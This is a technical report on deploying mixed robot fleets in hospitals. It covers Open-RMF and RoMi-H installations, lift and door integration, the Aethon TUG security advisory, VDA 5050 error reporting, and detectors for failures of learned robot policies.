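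A mutex group or an Action Dependency Graph removes the need to book the margin in this calculation, because the next robot can enter as soon as the previous one leaves. If a robot is always waiting, the corridor could handle close to 180 crossings an hour, however unpunctual the robots are. This is probably why the Open-RMF maintainer in the airport discussion writes that accurate predictions are "not critical at all", though very bad ones can make robots wait longer than necessary. But a queue takes up floor space. Three waiting robots are harmless in a wide hall, but outside a hospital lift they may block the beds.

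A learned policy might make a robot's arrival times less predictable, for example if it hesitates in front of a trolley or passes on a different side each time. It might also make them more predictable if it moves smoothly around people where a scripted robot would stop and wait. Neither *DeepFleet* nor Yan and colleagues measured how learned policies on individual robots affect shared traffic, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A direct test would be to run the same traffic plan with scripted and learned controllers, then compare arrival times, queues and deadlocks.

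An operator can get part of the answer by comparing predicted and actual arrival times in a single corridor. Fleet control already has the predictions, and the robots' position reports show when they arrived. If the errors are roughly normal, 200 crossings are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%. The operator should keep separate figures for each type of robot and for quiet and busy hours, because a single average could hide that a robot arrives on time at night but very late during visiting hours.

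## Installing a mixed fleet in a working hospital

A hospital usually has to prepare its building before shared traffic software can do much. Some doors open only with a staff card, many lifts don't accept commands from a computer, and the corridors stay full of beds and visitors while the installers work.

Most of the detail about such installations comes from three projects. Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tested Open-RMF in Tartu's university hospital and published their account in 2022. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has worked since at least 2018 on RoMi-H, its healthcare version of Open-RMF. *Scaling Open-RMF* (Vibhute and Oh, 2024) describes an installation by Intrinsic, whose engineers help develop the software. The paper does not name the site, so it may not be a hospital, but it had lifts, narrow hallways and heavy foot traffic.

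### Surveying the building

Wong (2022) reports in *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* that when Changi started using robots in 2015, it had to build dedicated lifts that could communicate with them. By 2022 the hospital had more than 50 robots, counting those used for surgery as well as deliveries. Its chief executive, Ng Wai Hoe, said the hospital could not keep adding lift systems for different robots.

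Slides in Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021) list further problems: each fleet had its own routes and chargers, and every new make of robot needed new software to connect to the same lifts and doors. Suppose three makes of robot use two brands of lift and two brands of door. Connecting each make to each brand separately would take 3 × 4 = 12 pieces of software. With a shared system, the hospital needs one for each make of robot and one for each brand of lift or door, which is 3 + 4 = 7.

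The survey also has to cover the exact route. In Tartu, the task was to carry blood samples from the intensive care unit to the laboratory. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes two doors that opened only on a signal, followed by a narrow, busy hallway.

Sometimes the survey shows that a smaller deployment makes more sense. Changi General Hospital planned to use four robots in its emergency department, but they could not enter lifts or open doors. According to the hospital's *Robots to augment the care team at the Emergency Department*, staff reviewed what the robots could cover, then created charging spaces and mapped routes on a single floor.

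Lifts can also limit how many robots are worth buying. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that adding robots increased competition for lifts in a simulation that used transport requests from Freiburg in five virtual hospital layouts. Suppose each robot occupies a lift for two minutes per ride. Four robots each making three round trips an hour would need 24 rides, or 48 minutes of one lift's time, leaving 12 minutes an hour for patients and staff.

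### Getting the maps to agree

Open-RMF plans traffic on the building's floor plan, but each robot finds its way with a map made by its own sensors. Installers have to make both and then align them. In Tartu, Valner and colleagues first marked the walls, doors, chargers and traffic lanes on the floor plan, then drove the robot around by remote control to record its map.

Small errors in the robot's estimated position add up over a long drive, so a map of a large area often comes out skewed. The Tartu team recommends mapping smaller sections and joining them in image-editing software. Someone should also check the map for false obstacles, such as a person the scanner recorded as a permanent object in the hallway.

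Installers in Singapore originally aligned maps by changing numbers until the result "looked OK", according to Changi General Hospital's *RoMi-H Development to Deployment*. A newer tool asks a person to click matching features on both maps, such as pillars and the corners of load-bearing walls. The software then searches for the transformation that brings the matching points closest together. Full automation is difficult because many buildings differ from their plans and furniture hides the walls. A rotation error of 1 degree misplaces a point 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, half the width of the corridor in the previous section.

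Robots in a mixed fleet carry their laser scanners at different heights, so a low scanner may detect the base of a reception desk while a higher one detects the wider desktop. The Singapore team recorded one three-dimensional map and cut it into horizontal slices, so each robot could use the slice at its scanner's height. This avoids a separate mapping drive for every make.

Robot traffic lanes should suit the people who already use the hallway. Valner and colleagues advise installers to keep robots close to the walls, give each direction its own lane where possible, and minimise the time robots spend near the lifts. They also note that Open-RMF assumes fixed walls, doors and lifts, so installers have to rework the map after a renovation.

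### Connecting doors and lifts

The Tartu hospital had no central computer that could open its doors. One door needed a staff card, and the other opened when somebody waved a hand near a sensor. The researchers built a small motorised device for each. When Open-RMF requested access, one device swiped a card and the other moved a sheet of plastic in front of the sensor.

The devices were good enough for a test, but their batteries ran out, and leaving a working staff card beside a door was a security risk. Valner and colleagues suggest wiring a controller directly into the door, but they warn that a hospital's security policy may forbid it. They expect other hospitals with mobile robots to face the same problem.

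Changi's design uses two programs for each lift. A "lift node" translates requests into signals for that lift's controller and reports the lift's state. A "lift adapter" supervises the requests from the fleets. The installer writes the translation only once for each brand of lift, and robots of any make can then use it. Doors work the same way.

The exchange continues throughout the ride. *A Procedure for Taking a Remotely Controlled Elevator* sets out these steps for a robot that has just entered:

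1. The software sends the lift to the destination floor and allows the doors to close.
2. The robot turns around to face the exit.
3. The robot waits until it detects that the doors have closed, and then that they have fully opened.
4. The software orders the lift to keep its doors open.
5. The robot drives to a fixed point outside.
6. The software allows the doors to close again.

If a visitor presses the button for a floor in between, the doors will open there, so the software should check the floor before it lets the robot out. A robot that stalls in the doorway after step 4 can put the lift out of use until somebody moves it.

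RoMi-H can also prevent the lift deadlock described at the start of the report. Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes a demonstration in which a robot called Temi-Bot waits outside a lift until Missy-Bot, a robot of another make, has left it. The two robots and the lift exchange data under TR93, a 2021 Singapore standard for connecting robots to lifts and automatic doors.

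Developers did some of this work outside hospitals. The engineering firm HOPE Technik connected a 25-year-old lift at its own premises, which suggests that age alone doesn't rule a lift out. Changi and the lift maker KONE tested robots at a community building and a science park, according to iTnews Asia's *Partnership integrating robots with smart building infrastructure*.

A robot with an arm may not need a connection to the lift. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’* describes how Moxi, a wheeled delivery robot from the American company Diligent Robotics, can enter lift codes by pressing the buttons at a hospital in Delaware. The Robot Report reports that the Moxi fleet has taken more than 125,000 lift rides. Pressing the buttons avoids building work, but other fleets have no record that Moxi is waiting for the lift unless its maker shares that information.

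Using doors and lifts takes time, and small failure rates add up. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* describes a robot that opened doors and rode lifts in a care home for elderly people and an office building.

| Test | Care home | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | 70 of 79 succeeded (88.6%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Lift rides | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
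| Door openings | 109 of 115 (94.8%) | 37 of 42 (88.1%) |
| Average time for a lift ride | 2 min 7 s | 2 min 48 s |
| Average time for a door | 1 min 45 s | 2 min 7 s |

At the care home's rates, a trip with two doors and one lift ride would succeed about 84% of the time if failures are independent. Those rates come from one robot and shouldn't be applied to Moxi or to automatic doors, but few hospital projects have published comparable ones.

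### The hospital network

Valner and colleagues chose a 4G connection over the hospital's public Wi-Fi because it offered more bandwidth and better coverage and avoided the hospital firewall. They still had to check the route for dead zones.

The robots at Intrinsic's site periodically lost Wi-Fi while moving. Vibhute and Oh describe two fixes. Each robot sent regular test messages to the server and restarted its Wi-Fi if too many went missing. The fleet adapter could behave in unintended ways without a robot's position, so it kept trying to recover the position and then planned a new path.

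The site's IT rules added work by requiring the software to run on local servers, communicate through a few approved firewall ports, and keep its data unreadable to an intruder who reached the server. Intrinsic's engineers kept Open-RMF's internal messages inside a local group of servers and sent all outside traffic through the port normally used for secure websites.

Singapore's National Centre for Infectious Diseases (NCID) allowed a very different arrangement. *Outbreak Preparedness*, by Tan, Pang and colleagues, describes a trial that connected a delivery robot, card-controlled doors and a lift through RoMi-H, using a commercial cloud service and mobile networks. Both arrangements can work, so an installer should get the IT department's rules during the survey, before choosing where the software will run.

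### The Aethon security flaws

In April 2022, Cynerio, a company that sells security products for hospital devices, announced five flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG delivery robots. It reported that hundreds of hospitals used these robots, which carry medicines and supplies and can open doors and take lifts (Cynerio, 2022).

The most serious flaw let anyone who could reach the server over a network take control of the robots without logging in. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Cynerio, which had an interest in making the danger sound serious, warned that an attacker could have delayed medicines, obstructed lifts or watched patients through the robots' cameras. CISA agreed that an attack would have been easy, but knew of no public attack tools aimed at these flaws.

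Aethon fixed the vulnerabilities in its TUG robot server with version 24 of the server software. According to HC3's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022), an alert from the US health department, the company checked every site for an active firewall and updated the systems. Some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware and an operating-system update. CISA advises hospitals to keep such servers off the public internet, separate them from the business network and use a secure connection for remote access.

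In a mixed fleet, one server may control several makes of robot as well as the building's lifts and doors, so a similar flaw could do more damage. But one server is easier to monitor and update than five. VDA 5050 and Open-RMF both leave monitoring and updates to the site, so the hospital should agree in advance who will install security updates and how quickly.

### Trial runs

Vibhute and Oh divide testing into four stages.

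| Stage | What is real | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Repeat tests quickly and find errors cheaply |
| Laboratory | The robots | Test the fleet adapter |
| Controlled environment | The robots, building and network | Find the limits of the site |
| Production | Everything, including staff at work | Certify the system and run it |

In the laboratory, engineers can use a device that imitates the lift's electrical signals. On site, they first send one robot through every lane and stopping point while monitoring the network. Once that works reliably, they add robots and stage the traffic conflicts they expect. Vibhute and Oh invite the client to test at important milestones, because clients are almost always better at finding bugs.

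Intrinsic's engineers needed other features that Open-RMF did not yet have, besides the mutex groups described in the previous section. The site had fewer chargers than robots, in some places one for every two robots, so the developers added a schedule that assigns each robot to a charger at set times of day.

A charging schedule can still go wrong, and Changi's slides cover several cases. If the charger is still occupied, RoMi-H sends the waiting robot to another one or puts it in a queue. If a robot docks at the wrong charger, the charger identifies the robot, which then moves. If charging fails, the equipment checks whether the charger or the robot is faulty, because the robot can go to another charger if the first is broken but needs a technician if the fault is its own. Changi's charger is wireless and works with any make of robot, but each robot needs an added receiver.

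Maintenance was another problem for Intrinsic because operators originally had to shut down a robot's entire fleet in Open-RMF to take that robot out of service, which interrupted the other robots' deliveries. The developers added a way to remove a single robot. Its queued jobs go to other robots, and staff can bring it back when it is ready.

Rare events need their own tests. Open Robotics' *A Common Language for Robot Interoperability* explains that Open-RMF has an interface for fire alarms. But the interface alone doesn't prove that a robot will clear an escape route. Vibhute and Oh recommend asking the site to trigger the real alarm and watching what the robots do, and having people interfere during lift rides.

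One of their sample acceptance tests requires two robots to meet in a lobby and take turns without help. A site should repeat such a test many times, because even if the robots pass 30 times in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, robots that meet 20 times a day would block each other about twice a day.

Singapore has tried to make this testing less dependent on individual hospitals. ROS-Industrial's *ROSCon 2025 & RIC-AP Summit 2025 Blog Series* (2025) describes a site where robot makers and installers can check their products against lifts, doors and building systems. Changi General Hospital also certifies installers. Its *Robotics Middleware For Healthcare (RoMi-H) Empanelment Program 2025* requires new applicants to build a simulation, connect real devices and make the system respond to emergencies. Certification lasts two years, with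 a partial re-test after one, and a named engineer has to sign off each installation.

### The Tartu field test

Valner and colleagues worked first in simulation, then in a building similar to the hospital, and then in the hospital itself. Their robot was a TIAGo made by PAL Robotics. They left its factory hardware and software unchanged but added a bin for sample trays, a touchscreen and a small computer with a 4G connection.

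For a delivery, a medical worker in intensive care put the samples in the bin and confirmed this on the touchscreen. Open-RMF opened the doors and sent the robot to the laboratory, where another worker removed the samples and pressed a button. The robot then returned to intensive care. It avoided moving obstacles and kept to the right of the hallway.

The robot delivered its samples, and the team published a video of one full run. The paper doesn't report how many runs the team made or how many succeeded or failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Only the TIAGo operated in the hospital, although the paper's title mentions a mixed fleet. The researchers ran it with another type of robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a separate test environment. The hospital test therefore shows that Open-RMF can manage a delivery through real hospital doors, but not whether it can manage traffic between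 robots there.

The team had to add a lot to Open-RMF. The TIAGo had no fleet manager, so they used Free Fleet, an add-on that passes destinations to each robot and returns its position. They built the door openers and wrote the software for the openers and the touchscreen. They also connected the loading and unloading steps to Open-RMF so it would treat the robot as unavailable while someone filled or emptied the bin.

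The paper gives no failure counts, so its list of remaining problems is the best guide to what might stop a delivery. The robot should have waited somewhere safe when the hallway became congested, but Open-RMF could not detect the crowd or hold the robot back in response. The shared obstacle map that Open-RMF's developers announced in August 2026 might help with this. Staff also needed to be able to stop the robot and push it aside, which gets harder as robots become heavier.

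The delivery also created work for laboratory staff, who had to leave the laboratory to collect the samples. The open bin did not protect the samples from tampering. The team planned to add a closed container and an arm that could hand over the samples.

### Demonstrations and routine service

Singapore has the most published examples of hospital robots connected to shared software, but they range from short demonstrations to daily work. The closest to a mixed fleet in real use was in exhibition halls that served as COVID-19 wards, where delivery, disinfection and telepresence robots worked under RoMi-H. Traffic was probably easier to manage there than in an ordinary hospital ward, because a hall has much more open space.

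At Changi General Hospital, delivery robots use lifts and automatic doors to carry sterile equipment to operating theatres, according to the hospital's *Six degrees of innovation*. In 2022 the hospital planned to begin introducing RoMi-H in most of its robots and infrastructure by year's end. It is unclear how far that work has gone. The health ministry has since recognised RoMi-H as the platform for connecting automation in all public hospitals, according to the hospital's *RoMi-H Empanelment Programme 2026*, but this does not mean that every hospital uses it.

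Sengkang General Hospital has the largest documented fleet of these sites. *Sengkang General Hospital (SKH)*, published by the robots' maker, Mobile Industrial Robots, describes 37 robots that carry surgical instruments, medicines, meals and linen. The hospital chose them partly because they could connect to RoMi-H. But they are all the same model, so their success is little evidence that robots from different makers can coordinate.

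The table also includes the emergency-department savings from Changi General Hospital's *Robots to augment the care team at the Emergency Department (ED)* and a company statement about Woodlands Health, another Singapore hospital, in The Sun's *NHG Health and ST Engineering team up to advance healthcare*.

| Site | Kind of use | Several makes sharing traffic? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
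| Tartu University Hospital | Field test | No | Successful delivery, no success rate |
| Changi lift lobby | Demonstration | Yes | Two robots take turns at the lift |
| Singapore Expo halls | Temporary service | Yes | Set up in under a week for more than 700 beds |
| NCID | Trial | No | 3.5 staff hours saved a day |
| Changi emergency department | Service on one floor | Not reported | 1.5 and 2 staff hours saved a day by two robots |
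| Sengkang General Hospital | Routine service | No | Too early for full financial results |
| Woodlands Health | Routine service | Not reported | 400 trips and about 100 staff hours saved a day |

The time savings are hard to compare. The NCID figure is based on 13 deliveries a day, which works out to about 16 minutes saved on each, while Woodlands reports 15 minutes per trip. Tan and colleagues also projected that the robots would save up to 5.31 full-time staff during an outbreak, based on 105 deliveries a day, eight times their baseline. The extra robot trips would have to share the same lift.

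Hospitals and robot makers produced nearly all these figures, and both want the projects to succeed. The figures cover trips and hours, but rarely failed deliveries, deadlocks or calls for help, and very little about effects on patients. A nurse at Sengkang said more surgical instrument sets were in circulation because dirty ones now went for washing immediately. This could matter for patients, but the case study has no measurements of delays or infections.

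Independent reviews find the same gap in evidence. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, an editorial, notes that TUG and Moxi were in use at many US hospitals without peer-reviewed evidence of their usefulness. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* finds that studies of robots in clinical laboratories are sparse and often come from pilots or vendors, but it cites a pilot at the Mayo Clinic in which a robot completed every specimen delivery without a human escort.

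### Moxi and learned control

Moxi is the clearest example of a hospital robot moving toward learned control. Diligent Robotics (2025) reported more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 US hospitals and said it was developing a model to turn sensor data directly into actions for both driving and handling objects. In August 2026 the company began sending Moxi 2.0 to hospitals, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026).

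Diligent trains Moxi 2.0's "Robotic World Model" on data from its fleet and says the model improves navigation, task completion and recovery from unusual situations. A world model usually predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, and a scripted planner could use those predictions. In its announcement, Diligent doesn't specify which decisions the model makes, so it would be premature to describe Moxi 2.0 as driven entirely by a learned policy.

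Andrea Thomaz, the company's chief executive, said that the earlier Moxi often had to move cautiously among people, doors and carts. The new robot processes its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster, which should help it react when a lift door opens or a crowd moves. Neither announcement compares the success rates of the old and new versions or mentions sharing traffic plans with other manufacturers' robots.

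The network is less of a concern than it would be if the model ran in the cloud. Moxi 2.0 runs its driving and safety software on board, so it can finish a job without Wi-Fi, and it can switch to a mobile network in dead zones. But Diligent plans to keep retraining the model as the fleet gathers data, so the robot's behaviour may change after the hospital has approved it. A later section covers approval of such updates.

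Omkar Kulkarni, the innovation officer at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, said that its Moxi fleet, which grew from two robots to three, had completed more than 40,000 deliveries and saved staff over 16,000 hours. That is about 24 minutes per delivery. The Robot Report earlier gave Moxi's average task time as 20 to 26 minutes, so the hospital may have counted the robot's time rather than the time a person would have needed. If a nurse could have made the trip in 12 minutes, the real saving would be half as large. Almost all the deliveries also came before the new version's rollout, so they are not evidence about that version's learned model.

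### What a better policy could fix

Better robot control would help most in the hallways. A learned policy might predict that a crowd is about to clear, find a good place to wait, or pass a bed where a scripted robot would stop. It could also improve handling, for example by giving samples to laboratory staff through their window. These abilities would help in Tartu, but the robot would still need to report to Open-RMF that it was waiting.

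Even a perfect policy could not add a second charger, fix a Wi-Fi dead zone, close a flaw in the fleet server or increase a lift's capacity. A fault in the shared software made it impossible to remove one robot without stopping its fleet. When Changi briefed installers in 2025, it listed four difficulties with mixed fleets in healthcare, of which only one, moving crowds, is mainly a matter of how robots behave. The other three were systems that could not communicate, connections to lifts and doors, and cybersecurity.

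A robot with an arm can make some changes to the building unnecessary. Moxi can press a lift button where another robot would need a connection to the lift controller, and a robot that could open ordinary doors would not have needed Tartu's motorised card. For a hospital with one or two such robots, this may be cheaper than changing the building. If several makes share a busy lift, the hospital will probably still need the connection, because pressing the button calls the lift but doesn't settle who gets in first. ROSCon in October 2026 included a talk by Changi's robotics centre on adding mobile robots with arms to multi-robot fleets, so at least one hospital is already working on this.

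## Detecting failures and handing control to people

A site with dozens of robots can't have a person watching each one, so staff depend on the robots to report trouble. VDA 5050 defines detailed messages for this. They work well for problems that a robot's software can detect, such as a lost position or an empty gripper, but if the software misses a failure, the robot reports success.

### How a robot reports trouble

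A robot lists all its active errors in its state message. VDA defines four error levels, which determine what the robot may still do.

| Level | Continue the current order? | Accept a new order? | VDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARNING | Yes | Yes | Dirty laser scanner |
| URGENT | Yes | Yes | Low battery |
| CRITICAL | No | Yes | Trying to pick up an object that isn't there |
| FATAL | No | No, a person must intervene | Robot has lost its position |

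The WARNING and URGENT error levels permit the same things and differ only in how soon someone should respond. No error at any level makes a robot clear its order. After a CRITICAL error, the robot usually stands still until fleet control cancels the old order and sends a new one. If nobody has programmed fleet control to do this, the robot could block an aisle even though it reported the problem correctly.

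VDA's table of predefined errors has 22 types. Sixteen concern messages that the robot cannot accept or carry out, such as an order that refers to an unknown map. The other six are driving errors, such as leaving a corridor or losing permission to be in a zone. None covers a failed pick, although a failed pick is VDA's example of a CRITICAL error. Makers can add their own types, but two makers may give the same failure different names, and someone then has to program fleet control to recognize both names.

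A robot sends a state message whenever its errors, actions or operating mode change. If the network loses a message that reports an error, the next regular message will repeat the error, at most about 30 seconds later.

### From waiting to finished

Each action in an order also has a state. For a "pick", the states mean the following.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| WAITING | The robot has the order but has not reached the shelf |
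| INITIALIZING | The robot is preparing, for example by raising its lift |
| RUNNING | The pick is under way |
| PAUSED | Something has interrupted the pick, such as a person in the safety scanner's field |
| RETRIABLE | The attempt failed, and the robot is waiting for a decision |
| FINISHED | The load is on board |
| FAILED | The pick has failed for good |

After a failed attempt, an action can become RETRIABLE only if fleet control allowed this in the order. Otherwise it goes straight to FAILED. When an action is RETRIABLE, fleet control can order another attempt, or it can give up, which changes the state to FAILED. A person can also load the box by hand and confirm this on the robot, which changes the state to FINISHED.

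Fleet control depends on the robot's own software for all these reports. That software also determines when the robot has passed a node by checking whether its estimated position is within the tolerance set in the order. If the estimate is a metre off, the robot can report passing a node that it missed. VDA includes a position confidence score from 0 to 1, but only for logging and display. Fleet control gets a true-or-false field for decisions, which shows whether the robot is localised at all.

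### One sample box, two robots

Suppose fleet control sends a robot with a scripted arm to fetch a box of blood samples, but a nurse has already taken it. The gripper closes on nothing, and its sensor detects no box. The robot reports the pick as FAILED and adds a CRITICAL error. Fleet control can then send someone to look for the box.

Now suppose the box is in its place, with a similar one beside it, and a learned policy controls the robot's arm. The arm picks up the wrong box and puts it in the tray. A sensor detects a load, so the robot reports FINISHED and drives to the laboratory. Every message is valid, and fleet control has no sign of a problem.

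The comparison is a little unfair, because the two robots faced different problems. If someone had swapped the boxes, the scripted arm would also have picked up the wrong one and reported FINISHED. On the empty shelf, the learned arm could have reported FAILED if its maker had fitted the same gripper sensor. A VLA outputs motor commands, not a status report, so the maker has to add something, such as a sensor, a timer or another model, to determine when the pick is finished.

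A scripted arm that goes to a fixed location usually picks the wrong box because someone put that box there, but a learned policy that chooses by appearance can also pick the wrong box when every box is in the right place.

The best remedy for both robots is to check the result separately. The order can include the box's identifier, and the robot can scan the barcode after the pick and report it. Fleet control can then compare the two identifiers before it sends the robot to the laboratory. VDA makes both identifiers optional, so a site that wants this check should require them in the purchase contract. The scan won't detect whether the arm drops the box on the way to the tray, but it would catch the most dangerous mistake here, delivering another patient's samples.

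### Detecting failures while the robot works

Researchers have also built detectors that run alongside a learned policy and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. Many use the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns camera images into motor commands.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that computes a failure score from a VLA's activations. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which means running the detector on other successful runs and choosing a threshold that only a small share, say 5%, would cross. On a Franka robot arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, and kept three tasks out of training.

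A common measure for these detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the three new tasks, no detector tested in *SAFE* scored above 0.64 on the real arm. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78 on new tasks. The limit on false alarms also did not hold in three of the five test settings, because conformal prediction assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

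Collecting failures for training is expensive, and some kinds may never come up. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents FAIL-Detect, a system that learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when a run looks different from them. The researchers tested it on policies that were each trained for a single task, including folding towels and cleaning up spills with a two-armed robot.

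FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever scoring method did best in each test. When the researchers used a towel of a new colour or crumpled it first, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successes. Setting new thresholds for the changed conditions helped, but a hospital can't do that every time it buys different towels.

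### Detectors from 2026

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs, activations far from those seen on the training data and disagreement between successive action chunks. If a robot computes a chunk of 50 actions and carries out 25, the detector can compare the other 25 with the start of the next chunk. Occasional changes of plan are normal, so the detector smooths the measured disagreement over time and reacts only if it persists.

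The researchers tested the detector with two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to the computation of each chunk. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Scores ranged from 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups to 1.00 for X-VLA on a kitchen task. This measure tends to be higher when failures are common, so it allows only rough comparisons between models.

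Comparing chunks doesn't work for every robot. The Gemini-driven humanoid in the first section carries out each whole chunk, which leaves nothing to compare. Real-time chunking might also weaken the signal, because it makes each new chunk fit the previous one.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, estimate how much of the task remains. They fit a simple linear formula to π0.5's activations during successful runs, then compare its estimate with the time elapsed:

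*s*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − (1 − *t*/*T*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the estimated share of the task remaining at time *t*, and *T* is the average length of a successful run. If a pick usually takes 30 seconds, half of it should remain after 15. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also retested the two 2025 detectors. The table shows the share of failures caught in simulation when 5% of successful runs set off a false alarm, and the AUROC on a real arm for tasks not used in training.

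| Detector | Caught by halfway | By three quarters | By the end | AUROC on new real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.81 |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.51 |
| SAFE, scoring each moment separately | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.69 |

Both versions of SAFE caught more failures than the probe by the end of the simulated runs, but did little or no better than guessing on new real tasks. A buyer should therefore ask for results from real robots. These results can also be unreliable, because the real test had only 20 runs per task. On a task of pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it didn't.

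The ranking also depends on the test. When the training included all six tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. But a plain average of their listed scores for each task gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which would put FAIL-Detect ahead. They may have pooled the runs differently.

None of these detectors is a good safeguard against a robot picking up the wrong sample box. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently ignores an instruction, because its activations and movements may both look normal. The progress probe could miss it too if the robot picks up the box at the usual speed. The barcode scan is cheaper and should work better for this. Detectors are more useful when an arm gets stuck, drops something or repeats the same failed movement.

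### Making an alarm useful to fleet control

Fleet control would need a standard error type for a suspected failure, a confidence with an agreed meaning, and a rule for what the robot does next. VDA 5050 has none of these, but a maker could send a basic alarm in the existing format:

```json
"errors": [{
  "errorType": "SUSPECTED_PICK_FAILURE",
  "errorLevel": "URGENT",
  "errorReferences": [
    {"referenceKey": "actionId", "referenceValue": "pick-0412"}
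  ],
  "errorDescription": "The pick is taking longer than usual",
  "errorHint": "Check the shelf and the tray"
}]
```

Another company's fleet control would not recognise this error type, just as it would not recognise the invented version key in the factsheet. The message also has no field for a confidence value, and fleet control is not allowed to base decisions on the free-text information field.

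Adding a detector's score to the message wouldn't be enough, because the detectors use different scales. One version of SAFE adds up its score over time, while the progress probe subtracts one fraction from another. A score of 0.8 could be alarming from one robot and normal from another.

An agreed false-alarm rate would help, but it doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be right. Suppose a robot makes 200 picks in a shift and 95% succeed. A detector that catches 64% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of successes, would raise about 6 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms would be right. If the shelves then fill with unfamiliar items and the success rate falls to 70%, the same detector would raise about 38 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so about 85% would be right. The most useful number for fleet control would be the probability that a given pick has failed. The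 site would have to check these probabilities against its own records.

The right response depends on that probability and on how serious a mistake would be. At 40%, marking every alarm as CRITICAL would stop the robot unnecessarily about ten times a shift. An URGENT error lets the robot carry on while someone looks at the camera image. For blood samples, pausing may still be better. If the robot's software detects that the attempt has failed, it can report the pick as RETRIABLE, which already has a defined next step.

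*ActFovea* (2026) describes a system with such a rule. The system checks whether the camera images are recent and match the arm's movements. If it can correct the problem, it tests the resulting action chunk before accepting the correction. If the images are frozen or out of date, it starts a limited fail-safe procedure. The system raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points when images were delayed, and it triggered the fail-safe procedure in every trial with frozen images. The system covers only faults in images and movement, but a site could ask for the same structure with any detector.

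### When stopping is unsafe

A wheeled robot can usually make itself safe by braking to a stop. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright. Suppose its centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and it is leaning 1 degree when its motors lose power. If it falls like a rigid pole, it will be leaning 30 degrees after about 1.3 seconds. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore make the robot fall on the person who pressed the button.

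VDA's pause command suits these robots poorly. A robot may report the pause as finished only when it is not moving, and VDA counts any change in the position of any part of the robot as movement. Strictly, a humanoid that shifts its weight to keep its balance could never report a finished pause. Makers will probably count standing in place as a pause, but a site should still test whether the robot stands, kneels or sits when paused, how long this takes and how much floor space it needs.

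A load can make stopping unsafe for any robot. If the arm freezes with a sample box half off the shelf, the box may fall. If the gripper needs power to hold on, cutting the power will drop the load. If the factsheet marks picks as not pausable, the pause command stops the driving but lets the arm finish. This makes sense for a short scripted movement, but it is riskier when a detector has just raised an alarm about a learned policy, since the same policy would finish the pick. A separate scripted routine that holds the load level and lowers it slowly would be safer, if the maker can provide one.

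Standards bodies have started to address balancing robots. A proposal posted by the trade association MTA explains why a new standard is necessary. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. A second part will cover their installation. Work on a German and European version began in March 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

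The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid on an ordinary hospital ward. A study group of the engineering association IEEE has proposed a broader framework for humanoids in industry, services and public places. The group calls for ways to measure stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report. Until such standards are ready, a site could keep people away from the robot by at least its full height, including any load it holds overhead.

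### How a person takes over

A robot's operating mode shows whether fleet control or a person is in charge.

| Mode | Who controls the robot | Current order |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC | Fleet control | Continues |
| SEMIAUTOMATIC | Fleet control, while a person sets the speed | Continues |
| INTERVENED | A person | Kept for later |
| MANUAL | A person | Cleared |
| SERVICE | Authorised staff, who can reconfigure the robot | Cleared |
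| TEACH_IN | A person teaching the robot, for example by mapping | Cleared |
| STARTUP | Nobody yet | Cleared |

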